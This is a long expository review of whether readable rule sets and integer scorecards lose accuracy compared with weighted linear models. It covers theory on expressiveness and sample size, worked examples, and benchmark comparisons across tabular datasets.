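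The published version, *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2020), shows that the rules used yes/no tests for low, medium and high values of each number, while the logistic regression also had the exact numbers. This made the comparison demanding for the rules. However, a five-feature rule can contain more than five tests, because each feature can supply several. The five-feature rule for a German credit dataset has 13 non-zero scores.

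Jung and colleagues also built a rule for bail decisions from 165,000 American court cases. It adds 0 to 3 points for age and 0 to 3 for earlier failures to appear in court, so a 24-year-old with one missed court date gets 2 + 2 = 4. Releasing everyone below 3.5 would free an estimated 79% of defendants, compared with the 69% judges released, and slightly fewer would miss court (13.0% against 13.3%). A random forest with 64 features did almost exactly as well. These results are estimates because nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges detained would have appeared in court.

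To explain the small losses, the group treat simplification as random noise added to the model's scores. If the scores of positives and negatives follow normal distributions with equal variance, then

AUC after = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC before) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within a class. Five-feature rules had an average γ of 0.22, which lowers an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.88. The argument depends on the noise being unrelated to the outcome. A badly placed cutpoint breaks that assumption if it hides the difference between ordinary cases and the extreme ones where most of the positives are.

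### How coarse the weights can be

In principle, whole-number weights need not cost anything on the training data. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, proved that whole numbers between −Λ and Λ can match the training accuracy of any given linear classifier if

Λ > X√P / (2γ)

Here P is the number of features, X is the length of the longest feature vector, and γ is now the smallest margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. If the weight vector is scaled to length Λ, every example's total is at least Λγ away from zero. Rounding moves each weight by at most one half, which changes a total by at most X√P/2. If Λγ is larger than that, no example changes sides.

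The guarantee can require large weights. With 100 yes/no features, at most 25 of them true at once, and a smallest margin of 0.05, the weight limit Λ must exceed 500. If only nine examples have a margin below 0.5, a limit of 51 suffices, provided we accept up to nine more mistakes. Weights from −3 to 3 are far below both limits, so the theorem does not explain why they worked for Jung and colleagues.

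The rounding method also affects accuracy. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes traditional shortcuts such as rounding each weight to the nearest whole number or replacing each with +1 or −1. Rounding to the nearest whole number removes every weight below one half. If two features always occur together and each has a weight of 0.4, they add 0.8 to the total before rounding but nothing afterward. Later methods check how rounding affects the predictions. *FasterRisk* (2022) does this for sparse logistic regressions. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) describes a version for intensive care that rounds one weight at a time to whichever whole number best preserves accuracy. It could round one of the two 0.4s up to 1 and the other down to 0. The biomedical conversion did not check the effect on predictions, which may have added to its loss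 from rounding.

Limiting both the number of features and the values of their weights can reduce accuracy. Ustun and Rudin used the records of 1,922 patients to build a sleep apnoea score with ten features and whole-number weights whose signs agreed with medical knowledge. On held-out patients, the score detected 61.7% of cases with a false positive rate of 25.1%. An L2-regularised linear model with 110 features did better on both measures, detecting 68.7% of cases with a false positive rate of 21.1%.

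### Where the cutpoints go

Lumadjeng and colleagues split every numeric feature once, at its median, to isolate the effect of yes/no values. They say their results do not show the best a scorecard could do. For rare events, the median is close to the worst place to split.

Creditcard is a severe case because each condition holds for about half of all payments. With three independent conditions, one payment in eight would meet all three. Even if that eighth included every fraud, only 1.4% of its payments would be fraudulent, so PR-AUC could hardly exceed 0.014. The reported PR-AUCs of 0.018 and 0.017 are about as high as this design allows. A single condition that held for just one payment in a hundred could reach a precision of 17%.

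The choice of metric widens the gap between the studies. The hypothetical rule that puts every fraud in the top eighth would have an AUC of about 0.94 but a PR-AUC of only 0.014. Jung and colleagues reported AUC, and in the 2020 version all of their public datasets had at least 10% positives. They also split each numeric feature at two cutpoints and then fitted the weights to the resulting intervals.

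A recent medical comparison supports the view that the choice of tests matters more than the coarseness of the weights. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, compared scoring methods on eight hospital prediction tasks:

| Method | Weights | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | fractional | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | whole numbers, several bins per variable | 0.72 |
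| AgentScore | one point per test | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | whole numbers | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, rounded afterwards | whole numbers | 0.64–0.65 |
| Optimal Checklists | one point per test | 0.62 |

AgentScore and Optimal Checklists both give every test one point, so the weights can't explain the nine-point gap in AUC between them. Optimal Checklists chooses from a fixed set of tests. In AgentScore, a language model proposes tests, including ratios and changes over time, and a program keeps those that work on patient data. The logistic regression did not have these derived features and might have improved with them, so its near tie with AgentScore doesn't prove that giving every test one point loses no accuracy.

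## What rules can and cannot express, in theory

Experiments on fitted models don't separate what a rule language can express from how well a particular method chose the rules, cutpoints and weights. For yes/no features, mathematics can separate them. Some rule sets are just weighted sums written differently. Two rules can express a pattern that no weighted sum of the same features can match, and some simple weighted sums take hundreds of thousands of rules to express. The more expressive model may still not predict better, because it usually needs more training examples to fit.

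### Rules that are already weighted sums

Any single conjunction is a linear classifier, like Flach's filter with two tests, even if some of its tests are negated. The rule "IF 'free' AND 'prize' AND NOT 'meeting' THEN spam" gives the same answers as the sum

free + prize − meeting

with a threshold of 2, because the total reaches 2 only when both of the first two words are present and the third is absent. An OR of single tests works the same way with a threshold of 1.

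An ordered list with one test per rule is a linear classifier too. Ronald Rivest introduced these decision lists in 1987, according to Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. Here is one for incoming mail:

- IF the sender is a known colleague THEN accept.
- ELSE IF the message contains "prize" THEN reject.
- ELSE IF the message contains "meeting" THEN accept.
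- ELSE reject.

The matching sum accepts a message when z is above zero:

z = 8 · colleague − 4 · prize + 2 · meeting − 1

A message from a colleague about a prize scores 8 − 4 − 1 = 3, so it goes through. A message from a stranger that mentions both a prize and a meeting scores −4 + 2 − 1 = −3, so it doesn't. The sign of each weight represents the rule's decision, and its size represents the rule's place in the order. The sum works because each weight is larger in size than all the later ones combined (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1), so no combination of later rules can overturn an earlier one.

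The same construction works for a list of any length, but the weights get large. Doubling at every step is more than this short list needs, but a list of 20 tests that alternates between "accept" and "reject" must have a top weight in the thousands if all the weights are whole numbers. The scores from −3 to 3 that worked for Jung and colleagues could not represent a long chain of exceptions to exceptions.

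Servedio notes that a decision list whose rules have up to k tests each is a threshold function of degree k, meaning a linear classifier over features that each record whether some conjunction of up to k tests holds. Any rule list is therefore a linear model when the right conjunctions are included as features. Including all of them quickly makes the feature set very large, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs.

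### Two rules that no weighted sum can match

Suppose a ballot is valid if exactly one of its two boxes has a cross. Two rules express this "exclusive or":

- IF box 1 AND NOT box 2 THEN valid.
- IF box 2 AND NOT box 1 THEN valid.

No linear classifier over the two boxes can do the same. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, it would have to satisfy four conditions at once:

- no cross: b ≤ 0
- box 1 only: w₁ + b > 0
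- box 2 only: w₂ + b > 0
- both boxes: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both, so L2 regularisation, more data and better tuning make no difference.

A linear model can compute exclusive-or if it has one extra feature, "both boxes", with a weight of −2. The sum box 1 + box 2 − 2 · both is then above zero when exactly one box is crossed, and zero otherwise. So exclusive-or is a reason to give a linear model some conjunctions as features, but only a weak reason to abandon weighted sums.

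With more than two features, exclusive-or becomes parity, which asks whether the number of true features is odd. Servedio credits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with proving that a threshold function for parity over n features needs degree n, so pairs and triples of features are not enough. Parity is also hard to write as rules. *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits* (Blais and Tan, 2013) cites a theorem of Oleg Lupanov that parity needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ conjunctions, or 512 for ten features. Changing any one feature changes the answer, so a rule that skipped a feature would fire on inputs with both odd and even numbers of true features. Each rule must therefore test every feature, which means it covers only one input.

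### Counting with conjunctions

Weighted sums are good at counting, and conjunctions are terrible at it. Consider a classifier that says yes when at least M of its N features are true. As a weighted sum it is about as simple as a model can be, with a weight of 1 on every feature and a threshold of M. As a plain rule set, where any firing rule means yes, it needs one rule for every way of choosing M features out of N:

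| Condition | Conjunctions needed |
|---|---|
| at least 3 of 5 | 10 |
| at least 6 of 11 | 462 |
| at least 11 of 21 | 352,716 |

These rules are clearly enough. To see why fewer won't do, choose any M of the features and look at the input in which exactly those M are true. The answer is yes, so some rule fires. Suppose this rule did not require one of the M features. It would then still fire if that feature were false, because turning a feature off can only stop a rule that requires it. But that input has only M − 1 true features, and the answer should be no. The rule must therefore require all M chosen features. It can't require any of the others, because they are false. So every choice of M features needs a rule of its own, and the number of choices is

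N! / (M! · (N − M)!)

Writing rules for "no" instead doesn't help with "11 of 21", because the answer is no when at least 11 of the 21 features are false, which is the same problem.

A function is monotone if turning a feature on never changes its answer from yes to no. Blais and Tan cite a 1954 theorem of Willard Quine that no monotone function of n features needs more conjunctions than majority, the function whose answer is yes when at least half the features are true. Linear classifiers with positive weights are all monotone, so none is harder to write as plain rules than majority, which is one of the simplest.

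M-of-N rules remove the difficulty by adding counting to the rule language. "IF at least 11 of these 21 conditions hold THEN yes" fits on one line, and a person can check it by hand.

M-of-N rules can also imitate unequal weights by listing a condition more than once. The six-word spam filter from the first section is an example. The size of each weight becomes the number of times its condition is listed, and a negative weight counts the absence of the word instead of its presence. The filter then turns into a single rule, "IF at least 8 of these 13 hold THEN spam", with this list:

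- "free", "click" and "account" present, each listed twice
- "prize" present, listed three times
- "meeting" absent, listed three times
- "thanks" absent, listed once

The message "Click here for your free sample" satisfies 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8 conditions, so the rule flags it, as the weighted sum did. The message about the prize draw at a meeting satisfies only 5. The same filter took eleven rules and 41 conditions when written with plain conjunctions.

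Servedio reports that some linear classifiers over n yes/no features need whole-number weights that add up to about 2 to the power n log n. A list that represented these weights by repeating conditions would be too long to be useful, so it makes more sense to write the weights down.

Another way to avoid needing so many rules is to let rules use one another's conclusions. "At least 4 of the first 9" is true if "at least 4 of the first 8" is true, or if "at least 3 of the first 8" and the ninth feature are both true. Built up this way, "11 of 21" takes 231 rules with one or two conditions each, instead of 352,716 rules, but a reader would have trouble recognising the result as a count.

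### How far approximation helps

Nobody needs a rule set that agrees with a linear model on every conceivable input, so the exact counts overstate the problem. O’Donnell and Wimmer (2007), in *Approximation by DNF*, asked how many rules it takes to agree with majority on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. (DNF, disjunctive normal form, is the logician's name for an OR of conjunctions.) They proved that for any fixed ε a rule set of size

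2^(O(√n))

is enough, and that this is the best possible up to the constant in the exponent. Exact agreement takes nearly 2ⁿ rules, so the saving is enormous.

This result is still no help in practice. *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form* (2020) gives an explicit version, with √n/ε tests per rule and about 0.69 · 2^(√n/ε) rules. For 10,000 features and an error of about 10%, that means roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules instead of 2⁹⁹⁹³. For 21 features at the same error, the formula gives 46 tests per rule, which is more than the number of features, so it isn't useful for small cases.

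For 21 features, however, we can calculate how well randomly chosen rules do. Forty rules, each requiring five features picked at random, agree with "11 of 21" on about 79% of all inputs on average. With 1,500 rules of eight features each, average agreement is about 89%. Carefully chosen rules might do better.

Most of the mistakes are on inputs near the boundary, where about half the features are true. If each feature is true or false with equal probability, a third of all inputs have 10 or 11 true features, right at the boundary. But when at most 7 or at least 14 of the 21 features are true, the forty random rules are wrong no more than about 4% of the time on average. Amano (2009), in *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority*, mentions this easier kind of approximation, which only has to be right when at most a third or at least two thirds of the features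 are true.

The approximation theorems assume that every input is equally likely, which is not true of any real dataset. A few dozen rules may come close to a weighted sum of many features when most cases are clear-cut, but not when most cases have only slightly more evidence on one side than on the other.

Amano also shows what happens when rules come in layers. For ANDs and ORs stacked d layers deep, the size needed to approximate majority grows as

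exp(Θ(n^(1/(2d−2))))

where Θ hides constant factors. A plain rule set has two layers, which gives the square root of n again. Three layers give the fourth root and four layers the sixth root.

The three-layer bound also applies to ordered rules. A decision list outputs "yes" if some "yes" rule fires and no earlier rule does. This condition can be written as an OR of ANDs of ORs, with about two gates for each rule in the list. An ordered list of conjunctions that approximates majority must therefore still grow exponentially in the fourth root of n.

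### What the language is missing

To match a weighted sum, a rule language needs a way to add up evidence. It can use M-of-N conditions, rules whose votes are summed, or chains of intermediate conclusions that keep a count, though these chains are harder to read. Using more conjunctions, longer conjunctions or a better order is a poor substitute.

The converted rules in the biomedical experiment did have votes, so this limitation can't explain their loss of accuracy.

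### Rule sets that fixed features cannot match

Since one added feature was enough for exclusive-or, we might try to make a linear model as powerful as any rule set by giving it a large stock of ready-made features. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, prove a limit on this strategy. Choose any N functions of n yes/no inputs, with values between −1 and 1, before knowing what the task will be. There is then some rule set, and some distribution of inputs, for which every linear model over those N features has

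loss ≥ ℓ₀ − ‖w‖ · √N / 2^(Ω(n^(1/3)))

Here ℓ₀ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and Ω omits a constant factor. The result covers the usual convex training losses, such as suitably scaled logistic loss. Unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially in the cube root of n, the linear model does hardly better than one that always outputs zero.

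The proof starts from a large family of rule sets, each with its own distribution of inputs. A fixed feature can correlate noticeably with only a few members of the family. When all weights are zero, the slope of the loss depends only on these correlations, so for a typical member the slope is nearly flat. Because the loss is convex, it can't fall faster than its slope at zero weights. A model with N features and a weight vector of limited length therefore can't get its loss far below ℓ₀.

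The rule sets in this family are short. A set of m rules uses a number of features proportional to m³, and each rule fires when every feature in a certain group is absent. A linear model with those m rules as its features would need only m weights. The theorem therefore applies only to features fixed in advance, not to methods that find their conjunctions in the training data, as rule learners do, or to neural networks that learn their own features.

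The bound is close to the best possible. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz cite an earlier result that a linear classifier can represent such rule sets using products of about n^(1/3) features at a time, which takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) such products.

The theorem describes growth and has little bearing on any actual classifier. Its construction uses 8 × 17⁶ × m³ features for m rules, which is about 193 million even for a single rule, so a text classifier with a million features is too small for the theorem to matter.

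### When the weaker model wins

Everything so far concerns the best model that a language can express. A learner has to find that model from a limited number of examples and will usually miss it. The error of a learned model therefore has two parts:

- The approximation error is the lowest error that any model of the permitted kind could reach.
- The estimation error is the additional error that comes from choosing a model on the basis of limited data.

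*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) uses the split between approximation and estimation error to analyse how requiring an interpretable model affects accuracy. It assumes that someone has marked certain models in a larger class as interpretable, without looking at the training data, and that the learner must pick the marked model that fits the training data best. It does not define interpretability itself. Under this restriction, the approximation error stays the same or rises, since the best model may be unmarked. The worst-case gap between training error and true error stays the same or falls, since fewer models could fit the data by luck. Accuracy improves if estimation error falls by more than approximation error rises.

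In the following made-up task, the restricted model is more accurate at first. The two classes are equally common. One strong feature averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. A thousand weak features each average +0.05 in the positive class and −0.05 in the negative class. Within each class, all the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

The restricted model is the rule "IF the strong feature is above zero THEN positive". The linear model uses all 1,001 features and sets each weight to the feature's average in the training data, after reversing the sign of the negative examples. (Logistic regression approaches the same relative weights under a very strong L2 penalty.) With m training examples, its accuracy is approximately

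Φ(3.5 / √(3.5 + 1001/m))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 3.5 is the sum of the squared averages, 1 + 1,000 × 0.0025.

| Training examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Linear model, 1,001 features | 76% | 83% | 88% | 95% | 97% |

All of the rule's 16% error is approximation error. The linear model has an approximation error of 3%, but with 50 examples its thousand weights are mostly noise, which adds 20% estimation error and makes it less accurate than the rule. By 200 examples the linear model is more accurate, and its advantage grows with more data.

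The rule has to test the strong feature, which is easy to identify here. With 50 examples, its average in the training data is close to 1, while the largest average among the thousand weak features is usually about 0.5. The rule's advantage doesn't come from its if-then form, since a linear model with only the strong feature makes the same decisions. An L1 penalty could also have removed many of the weak features. A fair test of rules on a small dataset therefore has to include a sparse linear model.

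Statistical theory gives general limits on the estimation error. For a class of models with VC dimension V, Dziugaite and colleagues give a worst-case gap between training error and true error of at most

O(√((V + log(1/δ)) / m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers over n features it is n + 1, as Servedio notes. For the biomedical classifier with over a million features, this limit would be meaningless with any training set of ordinary size. The limit is pessimistic because it ignores regularisation, which makes many of those labellings unreachable.

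For a finite class H, Servedio gives a simpler formula. If some model in the class is exactly right, a learner that finds any model consistent with

m = (1/ε) · (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

examples will have an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Take rule sets like the two-rule spam filter, with two rules of two tests each over a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Every test is one of 20,000 (each word present or absent), so there are at most 20,000⁴ such sets, and the logarithm of that is about 40. For an error of 10% and a 5% risk of failure, about 430 examples are enough. The catch is the assumption that one of these rule sets is exactly right. Real spam is not so obliging, and if the best two-rule filter misses half the spam, 430 examples will lead the learner to a filter that misses about half the spam.

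This analysis applies only when the readable models are a subset of the larger class, as are linear models with fewer features or coarser weights, and decision lists with one test per rule. Rule sets in general do not meet this condition, since the exclusive-or rules are not a special case of a linear model over the same features. Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that if the larger class contains a nearly perfect model, its error can fall in proportion to 1/m, whereas the error of a restricted class with no such model may fall only in proportion to 1/√m. The restricted class can then lose its advantage even on modest amounts of data.

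### Features that decide alone

A classifier can also combine rules with a linear model. *Learning Rules-First Classifiers* (Cohen, Daniely and colleagues, 2019) studies tasks where a few features determine the answer whenever they are present, and a linear model handles everything else. In one of its examples, a streaming service should recommend episode 4 of a series to someone who has just watched episode 3, regardless of the rest of their viewing history.

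In their definition, k of the features are rules. If any of them is positive, the label is always "yes". Otherwise a linear classifier decides, with a weight vector of length at most B. Combining the two changes the number of examples needed for learning but adds no expressive power, because on a finite set of inputs a large enough weight on each rule feature turns the combination into a single linear classifier, as with the weight of 8 in the decision list for mail.

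The difficulty for ordinary regularisation is that it penalises large weights, while a feature that decides alone needs one. In the worst case that Cohen and colleagues construct, each of the k rule features needs a weight of about B or more to outvote the others. The squared length of the weight vector is then around k · B², and so is the number of examples that a penalised model requires. Treating the rule features separately removes that cost. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of examples for a target error of ε are:

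| Method | Examples needed | With k = 20, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Search over all possible sets of rule features | (k + B²)/ε | 120/ε |
| Greedy selection of rules | (kB + B²)/ε | 300/ε |
| L1 and L2 penalties on one linear model | at least kB²/ε | 2,000/ε |

The full search is impractical when there are many features. The greedy method looks for a feature that is present in a reasonable number of training examples, all of them positive. It makes this feature a rule, sets aside the examples that the rule covers, and repeats the search. When no such feature is left, it trains a linear classifier on the remaining examples. The bound in the table is for a version that combines several of these classifiers by boosting, which trains each new classifier mainly on the mistakes of the earlier ones.

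Cohen and colleagues tested the simpler version on artificial data with 400 ordinary features and 20 rule features. Each rule feature appeared in 1 in 60 examples, so at least one determined the label in about 29% of examples. The greedy method was more accurate than logistic regression with either penalty, by the widest margin when there were few training examples. Allowing more than 20 rules made it worse.

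They also classified tweets as positive or negative, using 3,000 training tweets and about 6,500 word stems as features. No stem was a perfect rule, so they accepted stems that nearly always appeared with one label, such as "disappoint", "terribl" and "thank". The rules-first classifier again beat plain L2 regression. For example, it correctly classified a tweet about Boko Haram claiming responsibility for attacks, which the plain model had labelled positive. Accuracy rose as the method admitted more rules, then fell once ordinary words began to qualify as rules by chance.

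The theoretical advantage depends on rules that never fail. A stem that is right 90% of the time still overrides all other evidence when it appears, so one in ten of those predictions is wrong, including some that the linear model would have got right. The authors call softer rules an obvious next step but say the extension is not simple.

### Why noisy data may favour simple models

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr, 2019) makes a more optimistic argument, that a simple model nearly as good as the best one often exists. The paper defines the Rashomon set as all the models in a class whose loss is close to the lowest possible. It argues that if this set makes up a large fraction of the class, it is likely to contain a simple model.

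For example, suppose one model in 10,000 is nearly optimal, and the class includes 50,000 simple models scattered through it as if at random. The probability that none of the simple models is nearly optimal is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If only one model in a billion is nearly optimal, then almost certainly none of the 50,000 simple models is.

Noise comes in as a reason to expect many near-optimal models. If random errors flip a fraction η of the labels, then a model that disagrees with the true labels on a fraction d of inputs has a measured error of

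η + (1 − 2η) · d

With clean labels, a rule set that is wrong on 10% of inputs is 10 points less accurate than a perfect model. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the perfect model has an error of 30% and the rule set 34%, a difference of 4 points. Label noise shrinks the accuracy gaps between models, so more of them fall within any given distance of the best.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that when noise makes labels more variable and harder to predict, analysts compensate by choosing a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class is close to the best, so an even simpler one may do just as well. For ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty), the paper proves directly that adding random noise to the features increases the share of near-optimal models.

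Semenova, Rudin and Parr claim this conclusion only "under suitable assumptions" about the data and the class of models. Near-optimal models must make up a large share of the class, and simple models must be spread widely through it, because otherwise the simple models could all be in a region where every model is poor. The argument shows only that a simple model exists, not how to find it or that it will be a rule set rather than, say, a linear model with six features.

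*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions a case the argument does not cover, in which a complicated function produces the labels without noise. The function need not be complicated in the usual sense. Suppose the true answer is a count over thousands of equally important features, and every input is equally likely. Then, by O'Donnell and Wimmer's lower bound, no short rule set approximates it well, and none does much better than guessing. Flipping 30% of the labels would shrink the accuracy gap between these rule sets and an equal-weight sum to 40% of its size, but the sum would still be much more accurate.

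## Comparisons on tabular data

The proofs don't show how often real data contain the patterns that favour rules or weighted sums. To find out, researchers train rule learners and logistic regression on the same tables and compare their accuracy on held-out rows. On thirty such tables, logistic regression averaged 81.1% accuracy. The best rule learner averaged 83.2% but needed 143 rules. Most rule sets with fewer than 30 rules scored between 78% and 81%.

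### Thirty tables

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) ran this comparison in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* to test their rule learner, FERL (Fast Evidential Rule Learning). The tables cover problems such as diagnosing heart disease, scoring credit applicants and recognising handwritten digits, and a few are artificial. They have between 2 and 64 features and up to 19,020 rows. Every model learned from 60% of the rows. The researchers used another 20% as the test set and kept the remaining 20% for a different experiment.

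| Method | Average number of rules | Accuracy (%) | Risk-coverage area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | | 86.6 | 6.3 |
| Gradient boosting | | 85.6 | 6.6 |
| FERL-deep | 143 | 83.2 | 9.2 |
| Logistic regression | | 81.1 | 10.6 |
| FIGS | 28 | 80.6 | 15.2 |
| CART | 175 | 79.8 | 19.9 |
| NeuRules | 19 | 79.3 | 14.1 |
| FERL-medium | 43 | 79.2 | 12.7 |
| C4.5 | 254 | 78.2 | 18.1 |
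| FERL-compact | 6 | 77.8 | 17.3 |
| SamRuLe | 15 | 70.5 | 20.1 |

CART and C4.5 are classic methods for learning decision trees. Each path from the top of a tree to one of its ends, called a leaf, is a rule. FIGS grows several small trees and adds up their outputs. NeuRules and SamRuLe learn ordered rule lists. NeuRules uses methods from neural networks, and SamRuLe works on random samples of the data. Random forests and gradient boosting combine too many trees for a person to read.

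The last column measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the average of the error rates among the most confident 1% of cases, the most confident 2%, and so on up to 100%. Logistic regression and FIGS differ by only half a point in accuracy, but logistic regression does much better on this measure. A clinic that passes the cases the model is unsure about to a doctor would therefore lose more by switching from logistic regression to FIGS than the difference in accuracy suggests.

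FERL's rules are not all-or-nothing. An ordinary tree with the test "age below 50" sends every 48-year-old down the same branch. FERL gives the threshold a margin, which is wider if the best cutpoint moves around a lot when the program resamples the data. With a margin of five years on each side, a 48-year-old goes down the "below 50" branch with a strength of (50 + 5 − 48)/10 = 0.7 and down the other with a strength of 0.3. The support for a class c is then

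Π(1 − φᵢ + φᵢpᵢ(c)) − Π(1 − φᵢ)

where φᵢ is the strength with which the case reaches leaf i, and pᵢ(c) is the share of class c among the training examples there. Suppose 20% of the borrowers in the first leaf defaulted and 90% of those in the second. The support for "default" is 0.44 × 0.97 − 0.21 = 0.22 and the support for "repay" is 0.86 × 0.73 − 0.21 = 0.42, so FERL predicts repayment. Someone checking this decision has to read both rules and combine them, which makes FERL-deep more like a weighted rule set than like a list in which one rule decides.

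### Is the best rule learner really ahead?

FERL-deep was more accurate than logistic regression on 17 tables, less accurate on 12 and level on one. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared the two with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger wins and losses more weight according to their rank. The p-value was 0.31, so two equally good methods would differ at least this much about a third of the time. This doesn't show that the methods are equally good. A rough 95% interval for the average gap, based on the spread of the thirty differences, runs from one point in favour of logistic regression to five points in favour of FERL-deep. FERL-deep's lead over every other rule learner was statistically significant.

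Another problem is that the researchers are testing their own method against the others. Early versions of a method are rarely published, and researchers tend to keep the changes that raise its benchmark scores. For example, FERL-deep combines evidence only from the leaves of its tree. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez let it use the intermediate nodes as well, its accuracy on the same thirty tables was 80.6%, which is below logistic regression. They have a theoretical reason for leaving those nodes out, which is that the nodes' evidence overlaps with that of the leaves, but they also cite the better scores.

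FIGS and NeuRules, both other people's methods, scored 0.5 and 1.9 points below logistic regression. These gaps are probably a better guide to how much accuracy a typical user would lose, although researchers may tune other people's methods less carefully than their own.

### Curved and slanted boundaries

The averages hide how much the results varied between tables. FERL-deep and logistic regression were within three points of each other on half of the thirty tables. On the other half the gaps were large, with FERL-deep ahead on some tables and logistic regression ahead on others. Removing a single table, banana, cuts FERL-deep's average lead from 2.1 points to 1.0. FIGS and logistic regression have nearly the same average, but logistic regression was more accurate on 20 of the 30 tables.

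The banana table has two features and two classes, which form interlocking crescents when plotted. No straight line separates them, so logistic regression got 57.1% accuracy, little better than guessing. FERL-deep, whose rules can cover a crescent with rectangles, got 89.8%. In ring, another artificial table, one class surrounds the other, and FERL-deep led by 12.5 points.

Logistic regression had its largest lead on twonorm, another artificial dataset. Each of its 20 features is slightly higher on average in one class, by the same amount. A threshold on one feature classifies about 67% of cases correctly. A threshold on the sum of all 20 reaches 97.7%, which is the highest accuracy possible on this problem and is what logistic regression scored. FERL-deep scored 85.8% because it has to approximate a slanted boundary with steps parallel to the axes. This is a practical example of the counting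 problem from the theory of conjunctions. FIGS scored 93.5%, although its models are usually much smaller than FERL-deep's. It probably did better because it adds up its trees, so each tree can handle a few of the features.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that FERL-deep's advantage shrinks as the number of features grows (rank correlation −0.37, p = 0.05). This evidence is weak, and it comes partly from the artificial tables at both extremes.

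### The same gaps eight years earlier

An older comparison suggests that the accuracy gaps depend more on the dataset than on the program. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) built plain rule sets for 15 public datasets. Its program, CG, searches for the rule set that best fits the training data within a limit on total length, where a rule's length is one plus its number of conditions.

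There are far too many possible rules to list, so CG starts with a few and finds the best mix of them, temporarily allowing fractions of a rule. This solution implies a price between 0 and 1 for every positive example, which is high if covering that example would help a lot. CG then looks for a new rule for which

negatives covered − total price of positives covered + λ × length

is below zero, where λ is the price of length. For example, suppose a rule with two conditions covers 3 negatives and 12 positives priced at 0.75 each, and λ is 1. The sum is 3 − 9 + 3 = −3, so the rule is worth adding. CG repeats this until it finds no more such rules or runs out of time, and then chooses whole rules from those it has collected.

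The rule sets and logistic regression had the same average accuracy, 86.4%. The rules were ahead on nine datasets and logistic regression on six, but many of these gaps are tiny. On a dataset of finished games of noughts and crosses, the rules had 100% accuracy and logistic regression had 98.3%. The rules had a total length of 32, which is exactly the length needed to write down the eight ways of getting three in a row, at three conditions each.

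Five of the datasets also appear among the thirty tables, though not always with the same rows:

| Dataset | CG minus logistic regression, 2018 | FERL-deep minus logistic regression, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Magic (gamma rays in a telescope) | +6.3 | +6.9 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | +3.1 | +2.3 |
| WDBC (breast tumours) | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Pima (diabetes) | −3.8 | 0.0 |
| Heart (heart disease) | −4.7 | −5.6 |

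CG and FERL-deep search for rules in completely different ways and combine them differently, yet their accuracy gaps to the linear model agree to within a point on four of the five datasets. The exception is Pima, where CG produced a very short rule set with an average total length of 4.5. These figures suggest that using rules on a new dataset could lose five points of accuracy or gain five, and that trying one decent rule learner will give a fair idea of what others would achieve.

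### Thresholds for one side only

In the 2018 comparison, Dash and colleagues cut every numeric feature at its deciles, the values that divide the cases into ten equal groups, and gave the resulting yes/no tests to the rule learners. They gave logistic regression the original numbers.

A single weight makes every extra unit of a feature count the same. If both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, one weight can't capture that, but rules can with two thresholds. So when rules beat logistic regression, the reason may be the thresholds rather than joining conditions with "and". The comparison doesn't include a logistic regression over the same yes/no tests, which would have separated the two explanations.

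Generalized additive models come close to providing that missing test. They replace each weight with a curve,

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

and learn the shape of every curve from the data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, evaluated a new generation of these models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, describe the results as strong evidence against the idea that readable models have to be less accurate. They took the two additive models that had offered the best compromise, EBM and IGANN, into a larger benchmark of their own.

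That benchmark uses F1 to compare the additive models with logistic regression, two kinds of decision tree, and two other simple classifiers on 79 two-class datasets. EBM was slightly ahead of the rest, and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, was clearly behind. The other methods had no stable order. Neither ordinary trees nor logistic regression had a reliable advantage, even though the trees were limited to six successive splits and therefore to at most 64 rules.

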